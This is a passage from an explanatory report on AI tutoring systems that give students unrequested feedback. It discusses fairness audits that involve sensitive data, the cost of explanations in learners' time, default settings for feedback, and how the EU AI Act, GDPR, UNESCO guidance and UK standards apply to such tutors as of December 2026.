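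The auditor sees a code in place of the student's name. To check a sample of the pages on which the tutor gave no feedback, a person has to look at images of those pages, so the school needs to keep some images longer than the tutor does. It should tell students how many it keeps and for how long.

If she had pressed "My line is right", the tutor would have shown her how it read the sign and asked her to confirm it. If it had misread the sign, it would then have withdrawn its message and corrected its learner model. As she catches more errors during silent periods, the same calculation gives her a lower probability of needing help, and the tutor gradually reduces its support until it speaks only when she asks.

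### Fairness audits and sensitive data

Checking whether a tutor makes more errors for some groups of students requires background information that a school may not have if it collects as little data as possible. Testing the tutor on identical pages with different names avoids part of this problem because it requires no students' personal details. But these tests wouldn't show whether the software misreads the handwriting of students with a motor disability, so some audits need real student records.

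EU law now addresses this conflict. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows developers and users of any AI system to process special categories of personal data to find and correct certain biases, such as those likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. These categories include ethnic origin and health. Developers and users may do this only when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the data, use measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), not share the data with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The regulation does not require anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk class. The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January for a narrow scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

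The rule against sharing makes audits harder, because a single school may have far fewer than the 400 or so learners per group needed in the earlier fairness example. Each school could match its own records with the tutor's log and share only totals, such as "12 of 20 learners who needed help got it". Twenty schools with 20 learners from each group would provide the 400. Very small totals can still identify someone, for instance if a class has only one student with a disability, so schools would need to merge or withhold them.

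The special categories also don't include family income or first language, where audits of language models found some of the largest gaps. Ordinary data protection law still applies to this information, but a school can usually study it under less restrictive conditions.

### Explanations and interruptions

Each reason the tutor gives adds to the learner's reading. In Bahel and colleagues' study, students looked at automatic explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint. The calculus tutor sent each learner about four unrequested messages in 35 minutes, so explanations of that length would have taken up 2.4 minutes, or 7% of the session. If the tutor sent three times as many messages, the explanations would take up 20%.

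This favours giving the reason in one short sentence, with the rest behind a button. A tutor that must explain itself at length should also speak less often, because a longer message makes a false alarm more disruptive. If the full explanation raised C from 2 to 3 in the worked example, the threshold for speaking would rise from 0.40 to 0.50.

### The case for defaults and the case for choice

Most people keep default settings, so whether feedback is on or off by default largely determines who gets help. The argument for turning it on by default is that learners who avoid asking for help may be the ones who would benefit most from it. Gray and Hobbs describe research in which confident students were more likely to seek help but benefited least from it, while for less confident students, seeking help was associated with academic success.

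Opting out can widen the same gap. If the students who decline messages are mostly those who find mistakes embarrassing, a tutor that treats every refusal as permanent will end up helping the students who need it least.

One argument for letting students decline unrequested feedback is that the software often can't tell whether a student is avoiding help or doesn't need it. Another is that students need practice in judging when to ask for help. There is also the practical problem that a student who can't decline a message can still close the program, and then she loses the help she wanted too.

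These arguments support different defaults for different features. Brief error messages could be on at first, because a student can judge them after seeing a few and a bad one does little harm. Attention sensing should be off at first, because students are much less willing to share that data and the evidence that it improves their learning is weak. A refusal should take effect at once but not be permanent. The tutor could ask again after two weeks, or after several uncorrected errors, and accept a second "no" for the rest of the term.

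The law also limits the use of defaults for data. If a school relies on consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, students or parents must actively agree, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. It places duties on providers, who develop or sell a system, and on deployers, such as schools that use one.

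Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published that month, the ban applies to inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and the way a person types. One example of a prohibited practice in the guidelines is using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. The face-reading system in Han and colleagues' videos would therefore be illegal in an EU school, even with the student's consent.

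A tutor that records a wrong sign or a two-minute pause isn't inferring an emotion. Inferring from a student's typing rhythm that she is frustrated probably does count, even without a camera. Tracking where a student looks is not in itself prohibited, but using the result to infer an emotion such as anxiety is. Developers who want to respond to frustration can avoid inferring it by having the tutor ask the student how the work is going.

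### When a tutor becomes high-risk

The Act classes four educational uses of AI as high-risk: deciding admission or assignment to institutions and programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will cover systems already on the market by then only if the design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

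The difficult category for AI tutors is the evaluation of learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which is meant to help a student improve. Only AI that contributes to summative evaluation would be high-risk. The draft explicitly excludes tutoring systems that give personalised feedback and adaptive systems that adjust difficulty. It also excludes tools that students choose to use by themselves, unless these lead to a recognised credential.

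A tutor's reports can change its risk class. In one example from the draft, also given on the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, a learning assistant gives students feedback and writes a report with grades at the end of each unit. The assistant is high-risk because teachers use the report when they decide final grades. A pronunciation tool is not high-risk if no teacher uses its results for grading. A tool that recommends to teachers whether a student belongs in a beginner or advanced class is high-risk, even if the teacher can overrule it.

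The exemption for practice tutors is less certain than these examples suggest. The text of the Act, as reproduced by Media & Learning (2026), covers evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer" learning. The draft guidelines list recommending remedial modules as one use of such an evaluation, but they also say that adaptive learning systems should not be high-risk. A tutor that sends the algebra student to a remedial unit on brackets fits both descriptions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, and *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, gives August 2027 as the deadline for the final guidelines.

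### Disclosure and other duties in force

Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact with people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This applies to a tutor whether or not it is high-risk. A clear notice at the start would probably be enough, since the rule doesn't require a reason for each message. The requirement in the table above to explain messages therefore goes further than the law for a practice tutor.

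Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Systems released before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Because the marking is meant for software, it does not replace telling the student.

Schools and developers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. A school still has good reason to do more than the minimum, because a teacher who can override the tutor needs to know when it tends to be wrong.

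The GDPR applies to any tutor that keeps a learner model on an identifiable student. It limits data to what the tutor's purpose requires and gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Two of the nine requirements, minimal data and correction of the learner model, therefore already have some legal force in the EU. It is less clear how the right to correction applies to an estimate such as "probably can't expand brackets".

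### Advice from the Commission, UNESCO and the UK

The Commission also publishes ethical guidelines on AI and data for teachers and school leaders. A revised edition covers generative AI and the AI Act. It is non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published its *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* in 2023. It asks governments to protect students' data, train teachers, set a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI tools in class, and check that the tools are ethically and educationally suitable. Governments can turn this advice into law, but UNESCO can't impose it on a school or company.

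The UK is outside the EU, so the AI Act doesn't govern a tutor used only in British schools. The Department for Education, which is responsible for schools in England, published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and revised them as standards a year later. They cover harmful content filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance. Developers should test with a realistic range of users, test new versions before release and provide a way to complain. The revision added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. A tutor that gives full solutions could conflict with the cognitive development standard, so the standards address overreliance more directly than the EU's disclosure rules do. The standards are not themselves law, but some reflect binding duties on data protection and child safety.

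### Rules for a tutor that only gives practice feedback

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach a practice tutor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions in education | Binding since 2 February 2025 | Yes, if it infers emotions from biometric data |
| EU duty to support staff's AI literacy | Binding since 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 | Yes, for both developer and school |
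| EU duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU duty to mark generated content | Binding, including for older systems since 2 December 2026 | Probably, if it generates its messages |
| GDPR | Binding | Yes, if it processes personal data |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Probably not, if its results don't affect grades or placement |
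| Commission's guidelines for teachers | Advice | Yes |
| UNESCO guidance | Advice, mainly to governments | Yes, if it uses generative AI |
| UK product safety standards | Advice, for England | Yes, if it uses generative AI |

A school can move a tutor into the high-risk class without changing any software. For example, if a teacher uses the tutor's weekly summaries to choose between two final grades for the algebra student, practice data has influenced a grade. Under the AI Act, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, and the July amendment releases the original developer from having to help if it had clearly ruled out such a change. Developers can make this use of the summaries less likely by leaving out grades and deleting the summaries before the grading period. Students would also have less reason to fear that practice errors or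 declined messages will be held against them.
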